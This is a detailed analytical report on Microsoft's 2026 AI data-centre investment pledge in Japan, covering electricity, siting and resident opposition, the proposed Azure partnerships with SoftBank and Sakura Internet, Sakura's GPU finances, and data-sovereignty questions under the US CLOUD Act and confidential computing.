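Access to electricity matters more than its price. Japan has "relatively expensive electricity", as The Standard's *Microsoft to invest 10 bn for Japan AI data centres* noted in April 2026. A data centre that draws 150 MW around the clock uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year. At 20 yen per kilowatt-hour, a round figure close to what large Japanese users have paid in recent years, the annual bill would be 26 billion yen, or about $165 million. Each extra yen per kilowatt-hour would add about $8 million. Servers that cost $6 billion and last six years cost $1 billion a year, so a company in Microsoft's position would much rather pay a high tariff than have servers it couldn't power.

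The government wants data centres built closer to the power supply, arguing that data is cheaper to transmit than electricity. Sakura told the panel that a communications line costs about a hundredth as much to build and maintain as a power line. Sakura, whose largest site is in Hokkaido, would gain from the policy, but the basic point is sound. On 24 April 2026, three weeks after Microsoft's announcement, METI chose nine prefectures as candidates for clusters of data centres, including Hokkaido, Akita, Miyagi and Fukuoka. METI withheld the names of the towns to discourage speculation in land and grid capacity, according to the law firm Freshfields. It has also granted SoftBank 30 billion yen for a campus at Tomakomai in Hokkaido. *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons, also notes that subsidies exist for sites outside Tokyo and Osaka.

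All four of those prefectures are far from Microsoft's existing regions. A signal takes about ten milliseconds to travel through fibre from Tokyo to Hokkaido and back. Chatbot users wouldn't notice that delay, and a company training a model could put all its GPUs in one place. But availability zones have to keep copies of the same data synchronised, and Microsoft aims for a round trip of about two milliseconds between them, so a site in Hokkaido could not simply become another zone of Japan East. Microsoft would probably have to present it as a new region or a separate AI site, and either would be hard to hide.

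Builders are also scarce. Since April 2024, Japanese law has capped overtime in construction, generally at 720 hours a year, and the workforce has been ageing. Mallesons warns that labour shortages and rising land and construction costs, along with Tokyo's power problem, can delay projects significantly. Microsoft (2025) estimates in its Malaysian fact sheet that new facilities typically need 350 construction roles and about 2.2 million hours of work. If 350 people did all of it, each would work nearly 6,300 hours, or about three years full time.

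Microsoft has more control over GPU supply than over the other constraints, because it decides which country gets the next delivery. It told investors in April that the time from a GPU's delivery to its first use in its biggest regions had fallen by nearly 20 per cent since the start of the year. But it can't use the chips without a powered building to put them in.

### Objections from neighbours

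Opposition grew during the autumn of 2026, most of all in greater Tokyo, which has most of Japan's data centres. Residents there want rules on noise, heat and the safety of stored fuel, according to CNA's *Japan's data centre boom faces growing revolt from urban residents* (2026). In Kashiwa, northeast of Tokyo, one resident's house that used to face a field where neighbours played baseball now faces data centres 31 metres tall, and tests of their backup generators give off black fumes at least once a month, according to AsiaOne's *Japan's data centre boom faces growing revolt from urban residents* (2026).

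Residents of Hino, in western Tokyo, have called for a halt to three buildings of up to 72 metres planned by the property company Mitsui Fudosan. They asked how much electricity the site would use and how much heat it would give off, but the company had not told them by April, according to Shulman Advisory.

A dispute in the southern city of Kitakyushu has already delayed one project. The developer wants to build two large data centres beside an elementary school. It had planned to start construction in November 2026 but told residents in October that it would wait until later in the fiscal year, which ends in March, according to Fukuoka Now's *Kitakyushu plans resident talks as data-center construction is delayed* (2026). The city then set up a council with the developer and residents. It closed the first meeting, on 17 November, to the public and the press, and about 20 residents gathered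 at the venue to demand open talks, KBC's *データセンター建設で初の協議会* (2026) reported. A delay of a few months is short compared with the wait for a grid connection, but the project may face more delays.

Japan has no clear legal definition of a data centre and no rules on where companies may build one, and some projects have ended up in court, according to Jiji Press' *Data Centers on Rise in Japan (2)* (2026). Zoning law sets out which kinds of building each district allows, so someone has to decide which kind a data centre is. On 16 October the cabinet approved a written answer that left this decision to local building officials and licensed inspection bodies, case by case, the Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported, so a design approved in one city could be rejected in another.

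Some local governments are writing their own rules. Tsukuba, a city northeast of Tokyo, published a 12-page guideline in November setting out what it will ask of developers, according to Cloud Watch's *つくば市、データセンター開発ガイドラインを策定* (2026). Other companies are behind the projects in Kashiwa, Hino and Kitakyushu, but Microsoft would face the same neighbours and officials if it built in such places. It might also have to reveal a site earlier than it would like, so a city's planning meetings could be a better source for tracking the pledge than Microsoft's press office.

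### Whether Japan needs the capacity

Microsoft says nearly one in five working-age people in Japan use generative AI, which would be roughly 14 million people. The figure comes from its own AI Diffusion Report. Microsoft compared it with a world average that includes many countries where far fewer people are online. Its report on the second half of 2025 put the share at almost a quarter across the richer countries it calls the Global North. Japan is behind that group, which could mean that it has room to grow or that its people are less interested.

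The number of users is also a poor measure of how much computing is done in Japan. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as one user, and so does a programmer who runs several AI agents all day and uses perhaps thousands of times as much computing power. Users in Japan may also be using servers in other countries.

The 94 per cent of Nikkei 225 companies that use Copilot come to about 212 firms. Microsoft did not define "used by", which could cover anything from a trial in one office to a licence for every employee. The 212 firms would have about 10,600 licences in total at 50 each, but 2.1 million at 10,000 each, about a tenth of the more than 20 million paid seats that Microsoft reported worldwide in April 2026. Some firms are serious users. According to Microsoft, the trading house Sumitomo Corporation has introduced Copilot across the company and saves 1.2 billion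 yen a year with it.

Microsoft's statements to investors are somewhat stronger evidence, because the company is liable for misleading them. Amy Hood said in April that demand exceeded available capacity across "customer segments, and geographic regions", although she did not mention Japan. Other companies are also risking their own money on Japanese demand. NTT Data is building near Tokyo and in Osaka, and Digital Realty's joint venture plans to open another 24 MW in Osaka in late 2028. These investments are more persuasive evidence than a count of Copilot customers, though companies in the same boom can all overestimate demand.

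## How SoftBank's and Sakura Internet's computers would be offered through Azure

Microsoft wants to let Azure customers in Japan run AI on GPUs owned by SoftBank or Sakura Internet. This plan is the least settled part of the package. By early December 2026, neither partnership was known to have produced a contract, a trial or a launch.

### How the service would work

The joint release that Microsoft Japan and Sakura Internet published on 3 April is still the only public outline of the design. It assigns the computing to Sakura and the applications and management tools to Azure, but doesn't go into the mechanics. A service divided up like this would probably work as follows:

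1. The customer signs in to Azure with its usual account, and Azure checks what that user may do.
2. The customer sets up a job, such as training a model on 500 GPUs, and chooses Sakura's hardware for it.
3. Azure sends the order over a network link to Sakura's data centre, where Sakura's software reserves the GPUs.
4. The GPUs load the model and the data from storage in Japan and do the calculations.
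5. The results go back to the customer's application, while Azure shows the progress of the job and records the usage for the bill.

A cloud has a control plane, which issues instructions, and a data plane, which carries them out. One company normally runs both, but here Microsoft would run most of the control plane and Sakura most of the data plane.

Microsoft's Azure Arc software already lets customers use Azure's tools to manage machines outside Microsoft's data centres, including groups of machines that run Kubernetes, a common open-source system for distributing programs across many computers. SoftBank's new GPU cloud uses Kubernetes, so a connection through Arc looks feasible, but none of the three companies has said that it will use Arc.

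How well the split works would depend on the job. Training suits it, because the customer can copy its data to the GPUs once, then leave them running for days or weeks. Copying 100 terabytes over a dedicated link of 10 gigabits per second takes about 22 hours. A chatbot could also work this way despite the ten-millisecond round trip between Tokyo and Sakura's largest site, in Hokkaido. But a robot that corrects its grip 100 times a second has only ten milliseconds for each correction, so a manufacturer would have to train the robot's model in the data centre and then run it on a computer in the factory.

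In June 2026 Sakura began testing a connection between its Hokkaido site and Tokyo with the data-centre company Equinix and the telecoms operator NTT East, according to its July results presentation, *2027年3月期第1四半期 決算説明資料* (2026). Azure's eastern region is in and around Tokyo, so the service could use such a link. But Sakura did not say the test was related to Microsoft, and it would need a good link to Tokyo for its other customers.

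### Who would bill, give support and see the data

The phrase "through Azure" could describe several quite different services. The table sets out three possible forms, from the loosest to the closest.

| Form | Who bills the customer | Who helps first when a job fails | What Microsoft could probably see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakura sells its own service in Azure's online store | Microsoft, which passes the money on | Sakura | The customer's account and payments |
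| Azure's tools manage GPUs that the customer rents from Sakura | Sakura for the GPUs, Microsoft for the tools | Depends on the fault | Also which jobs run, and when |
| Microsoft resells Sakura's GPUs as an Azure service | Microsoft | Microsoft | Possibly questions and answers too |

Sakura says customers would use Azure's applications and management functions on Sakura's GPUs, which fits the second and third forms better than the first. But a listing in the online store would be the easiest to launch, and Microsoft could present it as keeping its promise.

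Support matters because a fault could start in Azure, Sakura's data centre or the network between them. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all three are working at once 99.7 per cent of the time. This means about 26 hours of interruption a year, compared with about 9 for a single system. Customers would want to know in advance which company has to compensate them if they lose three days of training.

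It is harder to determine who can see which information. Azure's management tools need at least the customer's identity and data on its GPU use. If the customer also uses an Azure application, such as a chat window for its staff, Microsoft's software handles the questions and answers even though the model runs on Sakura's machines. Either Sakura or Microsoft could hold the model itself in storage in Japan. Keeping it there wouldn't settle which country's authorities could demand access.

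In June, Sakura and Acompany, a Japanese data-protection company, tested confidential computing by running an AI model on Nvidia H200 GPUs, according to Cloud Watch's *さくらインターネットとAcompany、ソブリンAIの実現に向け国内データセンターのGPU環境を利用したAI処理の検証に成功* (2026). In confidential computing, the processor and GPU protect data while they work on it, so that the data centre's operator and staff cannot read it. The hardware can also produce a signed report of the software it is running, which the customer can check before sending the key to its data.

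The same technique could in principle keep a customer's model secret from Microsoft if the customer held the key. It would not protect text that an Azure application had already handled in readable form. The test covered only inference, and Sakura has not said that the Azure service would use the technique.

### Where the talks stand

Everything Sakura has published since April fits its own cautious account of the talks better than Microsoft's firmer one.

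The joint release does not mention a signed document, even a non-binding one. Sakura does announce such documents when it has them. Cloud Watch reported that on 18 November Sakura and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries announced a signed memorandum on possible cooperation in AI infrastructure, including data centres built from prefabricated modules. That project is also only under consideration, but it is formally further along than the one with Microsoft.

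Sakura Internet's *2026年3月期期末 決算説明資料* (2026), its results presentation of 27 April, lists the collaboration among a few alliances. The entry says that Sakura is collaborating with Microsoft Japan to widen the choice of AI infrastructure, while the entry above it says that Sakura and the Mitsubishi Research Institute have started to consider collaboration. Despite the difference in wording, the Microsoft deal was probably no further along. Its entry closely follows the first half of the headline on the April release, and the second half said that the companies had begun to consider joint development.

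The July presentation doesn't mention Microsoft, though it covers the tests with Equinix and Acompany, a customer win, trade fairs and even a new student ambassador scheme. The omission suggests that Sakura had no progress it wanted to show investors. It doesn't mean that the talks had ended, because a quarterly presentation concentrates on news.

Sakura's forecasts are better evidence. In July it raised its sales forecast for April to September by 1.5 billion yen, to 22.5 billion, but raised its forecast for the full year to March 2027 by only 0.5 billion, to 45.5 billion. The implied forecast for October to March fell by 1 billion yen, to 23 billion. Sakura attributed the changes to demand for its existing GPUs and to revised plans for its ordinary cloud. Any substantial income it expected from Azure customers by March 2027 would have appeared in the October-to-March forecast.

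Sakura could still have made a small agreement without announcing it. In April it promised to promptly disclose anything it was required to, but the Tokyo exchange's rules generally exempt business alliances that a company expects to add less than 10 per cent to its annual sales. For Sakura, that threshold is about 3.5 billion yen, less than its main GPU business brought in between April and June. The lack of an announcement is therefore good evidence against a large deal, but it does little to rule out a pilot with one or two customers.

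SoftBank is not known to have published its own release about the April plan, and its only known public commitment is Miyakawa's short statement in Microsoft's announcement. The two companies' 2023 alliance combined Azure and Microsoft's office software with SoftBank's mobile and fixed-line networks, according to SoftBank. The new plan differs in that SoftBank would have to supply computing through a Microsoft service.

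The first solid evidence that the plan is working would be a priced entry in Azure's public lists that names Sakura or SoftBank hardware. A named customer that had completed a real job would be stronger evidence. Failure would be harder to detect, because companies seldom announce that talks have lapsed and Microsoft gave no launch date. If there has been no trial by the end of 2027, it will be reasonable to assume that the plan has stalled, since linking existing GPUs to existing software should take much less time than building a data centre.

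### What Sakura can supply

Sakura has installed about 5,400 GPUs for AI since January 2024. The table combines the quantities and costs from Sakura's April presentation. The costs include some related equipment, and the largest quantities are rounded.

| Start of service | Nvidia model | Number | Cost | Cost per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | H100 | 2,000 | 11.5 billion yen | 5.8 million yen |
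| December 2024 | H100 | 840 | 5.0 billion yen | 6.0 million yen |
| June 2025 | H200 | 1,072 | 7.9 billion yen | 7.4 million yen |
| August 2025 | B200 | About 400 | 5.3 billion yen | 13 million yen |
| February 2026 | B200 | About 1,100 | 13.5 billion yen | 12 million yen |

This is enough to train a large language model. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter, or adjustable number in the model, for each piece of text the model processes. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion pieces of text needs about 840 billion trillion calculations. If each B200 sustains 900 trillion calculations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, 1,000 of them would finish in about eleven days.

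Sakura still has few GPUs compared with what Microsoft could install itself. A 150 MW site full of current AI servers would hold about thirteen times as many as Sakura has.

Most of Sakura's GPUs also seem to be taken. The newest 1,100 went to large Japanese business customers in February, and in July Sakura reported high use of both its new and older models. Azure customers would have to wait for other contracts to end or for new machines to arrive. The Hokkaido site has room for more GPUs, and on 28 July Sakura decided to buy 26 billion yen worth of Nvidia's next model, Rubin, with delivery due in January 2027. That would buy about 2,100 GPUs at the price of the last B200 batch, but Rubin chips will probably cost more, so the number is likely to be lower.

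In April, Sakura was still waiting to see how the market developed before buying more. It later placed an order, citing rapidly growing demand for AI computing. It did not name Microsoft as a customer, so the order is not a sign of progress on the Azure plan.

The purchase is very large for a company of Sakura's size. Its sales in the year to March 2026 were a record 35.3 billion yen, but it made an operating loss of 403 million yen because it had to pay for GPUs and new staff before they brought in much revenue. In the next quarter, April to June 2026, sales rose 49 per cent from a year earlier to 11.1 billion yen, and it made an operating profit of 1.2 billion yen. The main GPU business brought in 4.7 billion yen, about three and a half times as much as a year before.

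A Japanese government subsidy made investment on this scale possible. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry approved a plan for Sakura to invest about 113 billion yen in AI infrastructure, with the state covering roughly half, up to 57.5 billion yen (about $360 million). Sakura had invested 52.1 billion yen by March 2026.

At the April-to-June rate, Sakura's main GPU business earns about 3.5 million yen a year for each GPU the company has installed, or 400 yen ($2.50) an hour. A B200 that earned this average would take three and a half years to cover its purchase price, not counting electricity and staff. The government subsidy, which pays half the price, would cut that to less than two years. If Microsoft resold access to these GPUs, it could receive some of the benefit of the Japanese subsidy, depending on the price it agreed with Sakura.

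### What SoftBank can supply

In December 2025, SoftBank opened a computing platform with 1,224 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200. It planned to expand the platform to more than 4,000 GPUs, according to *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* (2025) from SB Intuitions, the SoftBank subsidiary that develops the Japanese language model Sarashina. The first stage has 17 cabinets, each with 72 GPUs that work almost like one very large processor. SoftBank has other GPUs, but this is the type it has promoted for its new cloud.

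Azure customers would share this platform with others. SoftBank (2025) said it would use the platform to develop Sarashina and to rent dedicated GPUs to customers.

SoftBank's GPU cloud is its most obvious service to connect to Azure. Customers could use it to train a model, or have their own software send questions to a finished model without managing any servers. SoftBank started a test version on 25 May and planned the full launch for October, but it is not known to have announced the opening by early December. In July, SoftBank and Yaskawa Electric, a maker of industrial robots, used the service in a trial to develop a system for handling soft objects, according to Cloud Watch's *ソフトバンクと安川電機、フィジカルAIの開発基盤に「AIデータセンター GPUクラウド」を活用した実証を実施* (2026).

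SoftBank also runs a separate cloud, Cloud PF Type A, using technology from Oracle, a Microsoft competitor. SoftBank (2025) announced it in October 2025 and planned to open it in eastern Japan in April 2026 and in western Japan in October 2026. The eastern site opened in April. The western site opened on 30 September, according to Cloud Watch's *ソフトバンク、ソブリンクラウドサービス「Cloud PF Type A」を西日本リージョンでも提供開始* (2026).

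SoftBank has a stronger position in its arrangement with Oracle than it would have in the one Microsoft has described. Oracle supplies the platform, and SoftBank installs it in its own data centres, manages it and sells more than 200 Oracle services under its own brand, according to SoftBank (2026). SoftBank also uses its own system for managing encryption keys alongside Oracle's. In the Microsoft plan, customers would instead work in Azure, and the Japanese company would be less visible to them.

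SoftBank's announcement with Oracle was also more definite than its announcement with Microsoft. It named a product and two opening dates, and SoftBank then opened both sites on time. SoftBank and Microsoft have not named a product or any dates for the Azure service. SoftBank evidently publishes dates when it has a settled plan, so their absence suggests that the plan for the Azure service is not yet settled.

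Google has a similar arrangement with another Japanese telecoms operator, KDDI, which offers Google's Gemini models from its own data centre in Sakai, near Osaka. KDDI announced in October that it would add other models from December and install Nvidia's Rubin GPUs in the year from April 2027, according to Cloud Watch's *KDDI、大阪堺データセンターの推論環境にAIモデルを拡充、2027年度には「NVIDIA HGX Rubin NVL8」を導入* (2026). Customers therefore don't have to wait for Microsoft to use American AI technology on a Japanese operator's machines.

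### The jump in Sakura's share price

Investors reacted to the April news as if Sakura had won something valuable. The rise of as much as 20.27 per cent that Telecom Live reported took the shares from 2,467 to 2,967 yen. That 500-yen gain was the most the Tokyo Stock Exchange allows in a day for a share that closed the day before at between 2,000 and 3,000 yen.

Sakura has roughly 40 million shares, so the rise added about 20 billion yen ($125 million) to its market value, although the company said that day that nothing had been decided. An investor who wants a return of 8 per cent a year would need 1.6 billion yen of extra annual profit to justify that increase. Later in April, Sakura forecast a net profit of 850 million yen for the year to March 2027. Investors were therefore valuing Sakura as if the news would eventually almost triple its profit.

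Some buyers may have expected other buyers to push the price up. Others may have thought Microsoft's interest made Sakura a more credible supplier to everyone, which would help the company even if the Azure service never opened. The daily limit also hides part of the reaction, because buyers could not pay more than 2,967 yen until Monday 6 April.

Sakura's later share price is a poor guide to the state of the talks. The company published its annual results on 27 April and raised its forecast on 28 July, and both gave investors reasons unrelated to Microsoft to revalue it. The price on the day the companies announce a contract or the end of the talks would be a clearer test.

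### What each side would gain

Microsoft would gain customers, such as government bodies with sensitive data, that want a Japanese company to run the GPUs they use. These customers could use Sakura's or SoftBank's machines and still pay Microsoft for applications and tools. Microsoft would also get access to GPUs without first finding land and power for them.

Money that Microsoft paid to rent the GPUs might also count towards the $10 billion, depending on how it defines investment. At the average rate Sakura earned between April and June, renting all of its GPUs for a year would cost 19 billion yen, or about $118 million. That is less than 5 per cent of the $2.5 billion a year that Microsoft has pledged on average.

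The main attraction for Sakura is access to Microsoft's customers. Income from its main GPU business fell from 2.7 billion yen in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.4 billion in the second, and Sakura said that it had to keep adjusting its prices during the following year because of competition. Orders through Azure could fill machines that would otherwise stand idle. But Sakura can reach some of the plan's intended customers without Azure. Microsoft gave developers of Japanese language models as an example, and one of them, Sakana AI, chose Sakura's GPUs directly in July for a model with a trillion parameters. Yaskawa also tried SoftBank's GPUs for physical AI without Azure.

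Azure can make Sakura's computers more convenient for companies that already run their systems on it. They could keep the same accounts, security rules and tools, and perhaps receive a single bill. But they would deal with Microsoft, which could later replace Sakura as the supplier. Once Microsoft has more GPUs of its own in Japan, it will have an obvious reason to steer customers towards them unless they insist on a Japanese operator.

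Sakura's operating profit between April and June was 11 per cent of sales, so it doesn't have much to share. Microsoft cut its standard fee for sales through its online store from 20 per cent to 3 per cent in 2021. At its present prices and with similar costs, Sakura would still make a profit after a 3 per cent fee, but it would make a loss after a 20 per cent fee. The plan also fits poorly with Sakura's strategy. In its April presentation, Sakura said it wanted to become a promising alternative to the giant clouds, and it listed the dominance of foreign clouds among the problems facing Japan's public sector.

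SoftBank is less exposed because it has a large telecoms business, its own GPU cloud and the Oracle service. In July 2026 it was also setting up an American company, SB Neo, to rent computing power to large US businesses, including hyperscalers, from the year that begins in April 2027, according to SoftBank (2026). In Japan it also competes with hyperscalers. When it announced the GPU cloud in May, it contrasted the hyperscalers' standardised global platforms with its own plan to adapt services to local companies, according to RCR Wireless' *SoftBank targets sovereign AI demand in Japan*.

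Sakura's bargaining position is strongest now, while its machines are busy and GPUs are scarce. It would be wise to ask Microsoft for a minimum payment over several years before buying GPUs specifically for Azure customers. Without one, Sakura would carry the risk of idle machines while Microsoft kept the customers.

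## Testing the claim that Japan keeps control of its data

Microsoft could keep all of a customer's data in Japan and still have to hand it to American investigators, because US law covers data a company controls, wherever it is stored. The partnership with SoftBank and Sakura might change that, depending on technical and contractual details that none of the three companies had published by early December 2026.

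### What Takaichi and Microsoft said

In her written statement for Microsoft's announcement, Takaichi welcomed the 1.6 trillion yen investment, but she mentioned data sovereignty only in connection with SoftBank's and Sakura's GPUs. She called the ability to use those GPUs with a cloud service "highly significant" for safeguarding data sovereignty. She did not say that Microsoft's own data centres would give Japan more control over its data. The service with SoftBank and Sakura is still under discussion.

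Microsoft itself promised "data residency" and infrastructure that would operate "on Japan's terms". The announcement uses "data sovereignty" only in quotations from Takaichi and from Miyakawa of SoftBank. Residency is the narrower promise, and Microsoft could keep it without giving anyone in Japan a say over who reads the data. The announcement does not mention encryption keys or demands from foreign courts.

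### Location, operation, keys and courts

"Sovereignty" runs together four separate questions, and a service can do well on one and badly on another.

Location is the easiest to check. An Azure customer chooses a region, such as Japan East, and Microsoft keeps the main copy of the customer's data there. But a cloud service also produces backups, activity logs and support files, which a residency promise may not cover. The promise for GitHub Enterprise Cloud covers "code and repository data", and an American company still runs the service wherever that data is stored.

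Operation concerns whose staff can log in to the machines, change their software or turn them off. An engineer in Seattle with administrator rights can often do more with a server in Osaka than a technician standing next to it.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Azure encrypts stored data automatically, but Microsoft manages the keys by default. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but it doesn't protect the data from Microsoft. Customers can manage their own keys instead, though an Azure service usually still needs permission to use the key whenever it works on the data.

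Courts can order a company to hand over data if they have jurisdiction over it, so a company that operates in several countries can receive orders from all of them.

| Arrangement | Where the data is | Who runs the machines | Who holds the keys | Whose courts can order the provider to hand over data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Azure in Japan | Japan, if the customer chooses a Japanese region and the service keeps everything there | Microsoft | Microsoft, unless the customer manages its own | American and Japanese |
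| Azure with a partner's GPUs | Japan, according to Microsoft | SoftBank or Sakura for the GPUs, Microsoft for the management tools | Not disclosed | Japanese for the partner, American for anything Microsoft controls |
| Azure Local, disconnected | The customer's own site | The customer or its contractor | The customer | American only for what the customer sends to Microsoft |
| Wholly Japanese cloud | Japan | A Japanese company | That company or the customer | Japanese, and American if the company has strong enough ties to the US |

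None of these arrangements protects a customer from legal orders addressed to it directly. A Japanese manufacturer with an American subsidiary may receive an American subpoena no matter which cloud it uses.

Azure Local runs on the customer's own machines and gives the customer the most control of any Microsoft option. Since February, those machines have been able to run with no connection to the public cloud. When they run that way, Microsoft has almost nothing to hand over. The customer still depends on Microsoft for security fixes and has to buy the hardware. That may suit a ministry or a power company with sensitive records, but not a start-up that needs 1,000 GPUs for eleven days to train a model. At the price Sakura paid, 1,000 B200s would cost about 12 billion yen. Renting them for eleven days at Sakura's average income per GPU would cost about 106 million yen, perhaps somewhat more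 because B200s are among Sakura's newest GPUs.

Customers can also avoid Microsoft altogether. On 8 October Sakura launched a managed service that lets companies run their own AI models in a dedicated environment, according to Cloud Watch's *さくらインターネット、企業が専用で利用できる生成AI基盤「さくらのAI Engine プライベートエディション」を提供* (2026). SoftBank announced in June that it would offer the Japanese model Sarashina on its Cloud PF Type A, according to Cloud Watch's *ソフトバンク、ソブリンクラウドサービス「Cloud PF Type A」で国産生成AI「Sarashina」を提供* (2026). SoftBank markets this cloud as sovereign, although it runs on Oracle's platform. Sakura's service is Japanese above the chip level, but its GPUs come from Nvidia.

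### What American authorities can demand

The US law at issue, the CLOUD Act, grew out of a dispute between Microsoft and the American government. In 2013 investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that the warrant did not apply to emails stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, and the justices dismissed the case as moot.

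Congress did this by amending the Stored Communications Act, the law under which American investigators get data from email and cloud companies. A provider must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if the data is abroad. In a 2019 paper on the Act, the U.S. Department of Justice said the amendment "simply codified" the law and practice from before the 2016 ruling and gave investigators no new authority to acquire data. That fairly describes what investigators did before 2016, but Microsoft had won its case, and after the Act it could no longer use the same argument.

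The second part of the Act, as Collins and Dike explain in *DOJ Releases White Paper Addressing Scope & Implications of CLOUD Act*, allows the US to sign agreements under which each country's investigators can send orders directly to the other's providers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) presents this as help for foreign police, who had found the usual requests between governments too cumbersome. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but Japan is not known to have one.

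The Act has limits. Investigators need a warrant to get the contents of a customer's files, and a judge must first find probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. Under 2017 Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should also ask a business for its own data, where practical, before going to its cloud provider. Account details and some usage records are easier to get. Intelligence agencies have separate powers, and a 2008 surveillance law has let them collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a warrant for each person.

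Japan's lack of an agreement weakens one of the safeguards. The Act gives providers a specific right to challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has an agreement with the US. For data in Japan, Microsoft would have to rely on comity, an older principle under which a judge weighs the interests of both countries. It could still win, but the outcome would be harder to predict.

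Microsoft says it examines each demand, tries to send investigators to the customer and goes to court when it has legal grounds. It fought the Dublin case for more than four years, but it can't promise to win. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, and added that it had never happened. The same limit applies in Japan because it comes from American law.

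The risk is small for most Japanese companies, because American prosecutors have little reason to want a robot maker's training data. The risk is larger for companies that might face an American case about bribery, export controls or price fixing. In the 2010s the Justice Department prosecuted dozens of car-parts companies, most of them Japanese, for fixing prices.

### Whether a partner's GPUs would change the answer

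Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*, emphasise that the CLOUD Act's reach depends on who controls data, not where it is located. American courts have used different tests of control in other kinds of case. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, while others apply a broader test, whether it could obtain the data in practice. If Microsoft's contract with Sakura gave it no right to a customer's files but its administrators could copy them, Microsoft would have control under the broader test but perhaps not under the first.

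How the partner service divides the work therefore matters more than whether a Japanese company owns the building. If a carmaker keeps its designs on Sakura's disks, with keys that Microsoft cannot use, and Azure only starts and stops the jobs, Microsoft could hand over little more than account details and a record of which jobs ran. But if the carmaker's engineers ask the model questions through an Azure chat application that stores their conversations in Japan East, Microsoft would control those conversations, and an American court could demand them even though the model ran in Hokkaido.

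American courts can reach a Japanese operator as well. The Justice Department's description of the law refers to companies "subject to our jurisdiction", a wider group than American companies. SoftBank is setting up a business in the US to rent out computing power, and the more business it does there, the easier it will be for a prosecutor to argue that it is subject to American orders. Sakura looks less exposed, though its April results presentation mentions possible expansion abroad, in Asia and elsewhere.

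American investigators who could not reach Sakura Internet directly could still ask the Japanese government for help under a bilateral treaty in force since 2006. Japanese authorities would then decide whether to demand the data, which is close to what most people mean by sovereignty. Japanese police also make their own requests, and since August 2023 Sakura has published how many it receives and answers.

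### What confidential computing can hide

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it. Confidential computing is meant to protect data during the calculation as well. According to Cloud Watch, Sakura and Acompany switched on Intel's protection for the processor and Nvidia's for the GPU at the same time in their June test. The companies said nobody had tested this combination in a Japanese data centre before.

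A system of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with a key that stays inside the chip. Sakura's administrators can shut the area down but cannot read it.
2. Software in the protected area checks that the GPU is genuine and opens an encrypted connection to it.
3. The customer checks the hardware's signed report on its software, a step called remote attestation, and then sends the key to its model and data.
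4. The model answers questions inside the protected hardware, which encrypts the answers before they leave.

Acompany's *Confidential Computing for Sovereign AI* (2026), a set of slides for an industry conference, reports that remote attestation worked on Sakura's machines. The company also ran a model made by NEC, a Japanese electronics company, in a similar environment with AMD processors. The wait for the first piece of an answer grew by at most about 10 per cent, so a wait of half a second would become at most about 0.55 seconds. That is a small delay for a bank or a hospital. However, Acompany sells this technology, and the figure measures only the wait for the start of an answer, not the training of a model on hundreds of GPUs.

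If a customer used this method and kept its own keys, neither Sakura nor Microsoft could give investigators anything readable from the protected area. The CLOUD Act does not require a provider to be able to decrypt data. The technology could therefore protect data that never leaves that area better than storing it in Japan or using a Japanese operator would.

It has weaknesses too. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to spy on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys that let them forge attestation reports, including reports for machines that used Intel's and Nvidia's protections. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a data centre's operator has. Customers would still have to trust Sakura not to attach such a device, although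 that requires much less trust than giving it free access to their data. They would also have to trust Intel and Nvidia, both American companies, whose certificates show that the hardware is genuine.

No form of encryption keeps a service running. Acompany acknowledges in its slides that technology can keep data secret and show that nobody has tampered with the software, but that only a customer's choice of supplier can prevent someone else from switching the service off. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy from its email and other services after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara, although India had imposed no such sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off.

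In 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The Japanese announcement contains no such promise. If Azure stopped working in Japan, Sakura's GPUs would keep running, but customers who could reach them only through Azure would lose access.

This protection may also be unavailable in Japan. Acompany says in its slides that confidential virtual machines, the form in which cloud companies usually rent it out, "aren't available in the Japan region", but doesn't name a cloud. Azure customers would need to check its current list of machine types for the region and GPU they want.

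### Japan's economic security policy

Under Japan's 2022 economic security law, the government designates goods that the country cannot do without and subsidises companies that promise to secure their supply. The first list included cloud software as well as semiconductors, batteries, antibiotics and fertiliser. METI's subsidy for Sakura's GPUs comes from this programme, under which METI has also approved up to about 42 billion yen for SoftBank's computing infrastructure.

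The law covers buyers as well. Since May 2024, designated companies in sectors such as electricity, banking and telecoms have had to submit plans to the government, including information about suppliers, before they install important equipment or hire someone else to maintain it. A bank that wanted to move a core system to Azure with Sakura's GPUs might have to explain the roles of Microsoft and Sakura, so the government could learn how they divide the work before the public does.

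METI's largest AI commitment is to Noetra, a developer led by SoftBank that is due to receive up to 1 trillion yen in public support. Noetra will build a 140 MW data centre with 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs to develop models for robots and other physical AI, as Nvidia (2026) announced in July. It will make the trained models widely available to Japanese developers and businesses. The site would have about five times as many GPUs as Sakura has installed, and about as much capacity as Microsoft's whole pledge is likely to add. A Japanese company will decide what runs on the site, which meets one meaning of sovereignty, but the site will still need American chips, whose export the US government controls.

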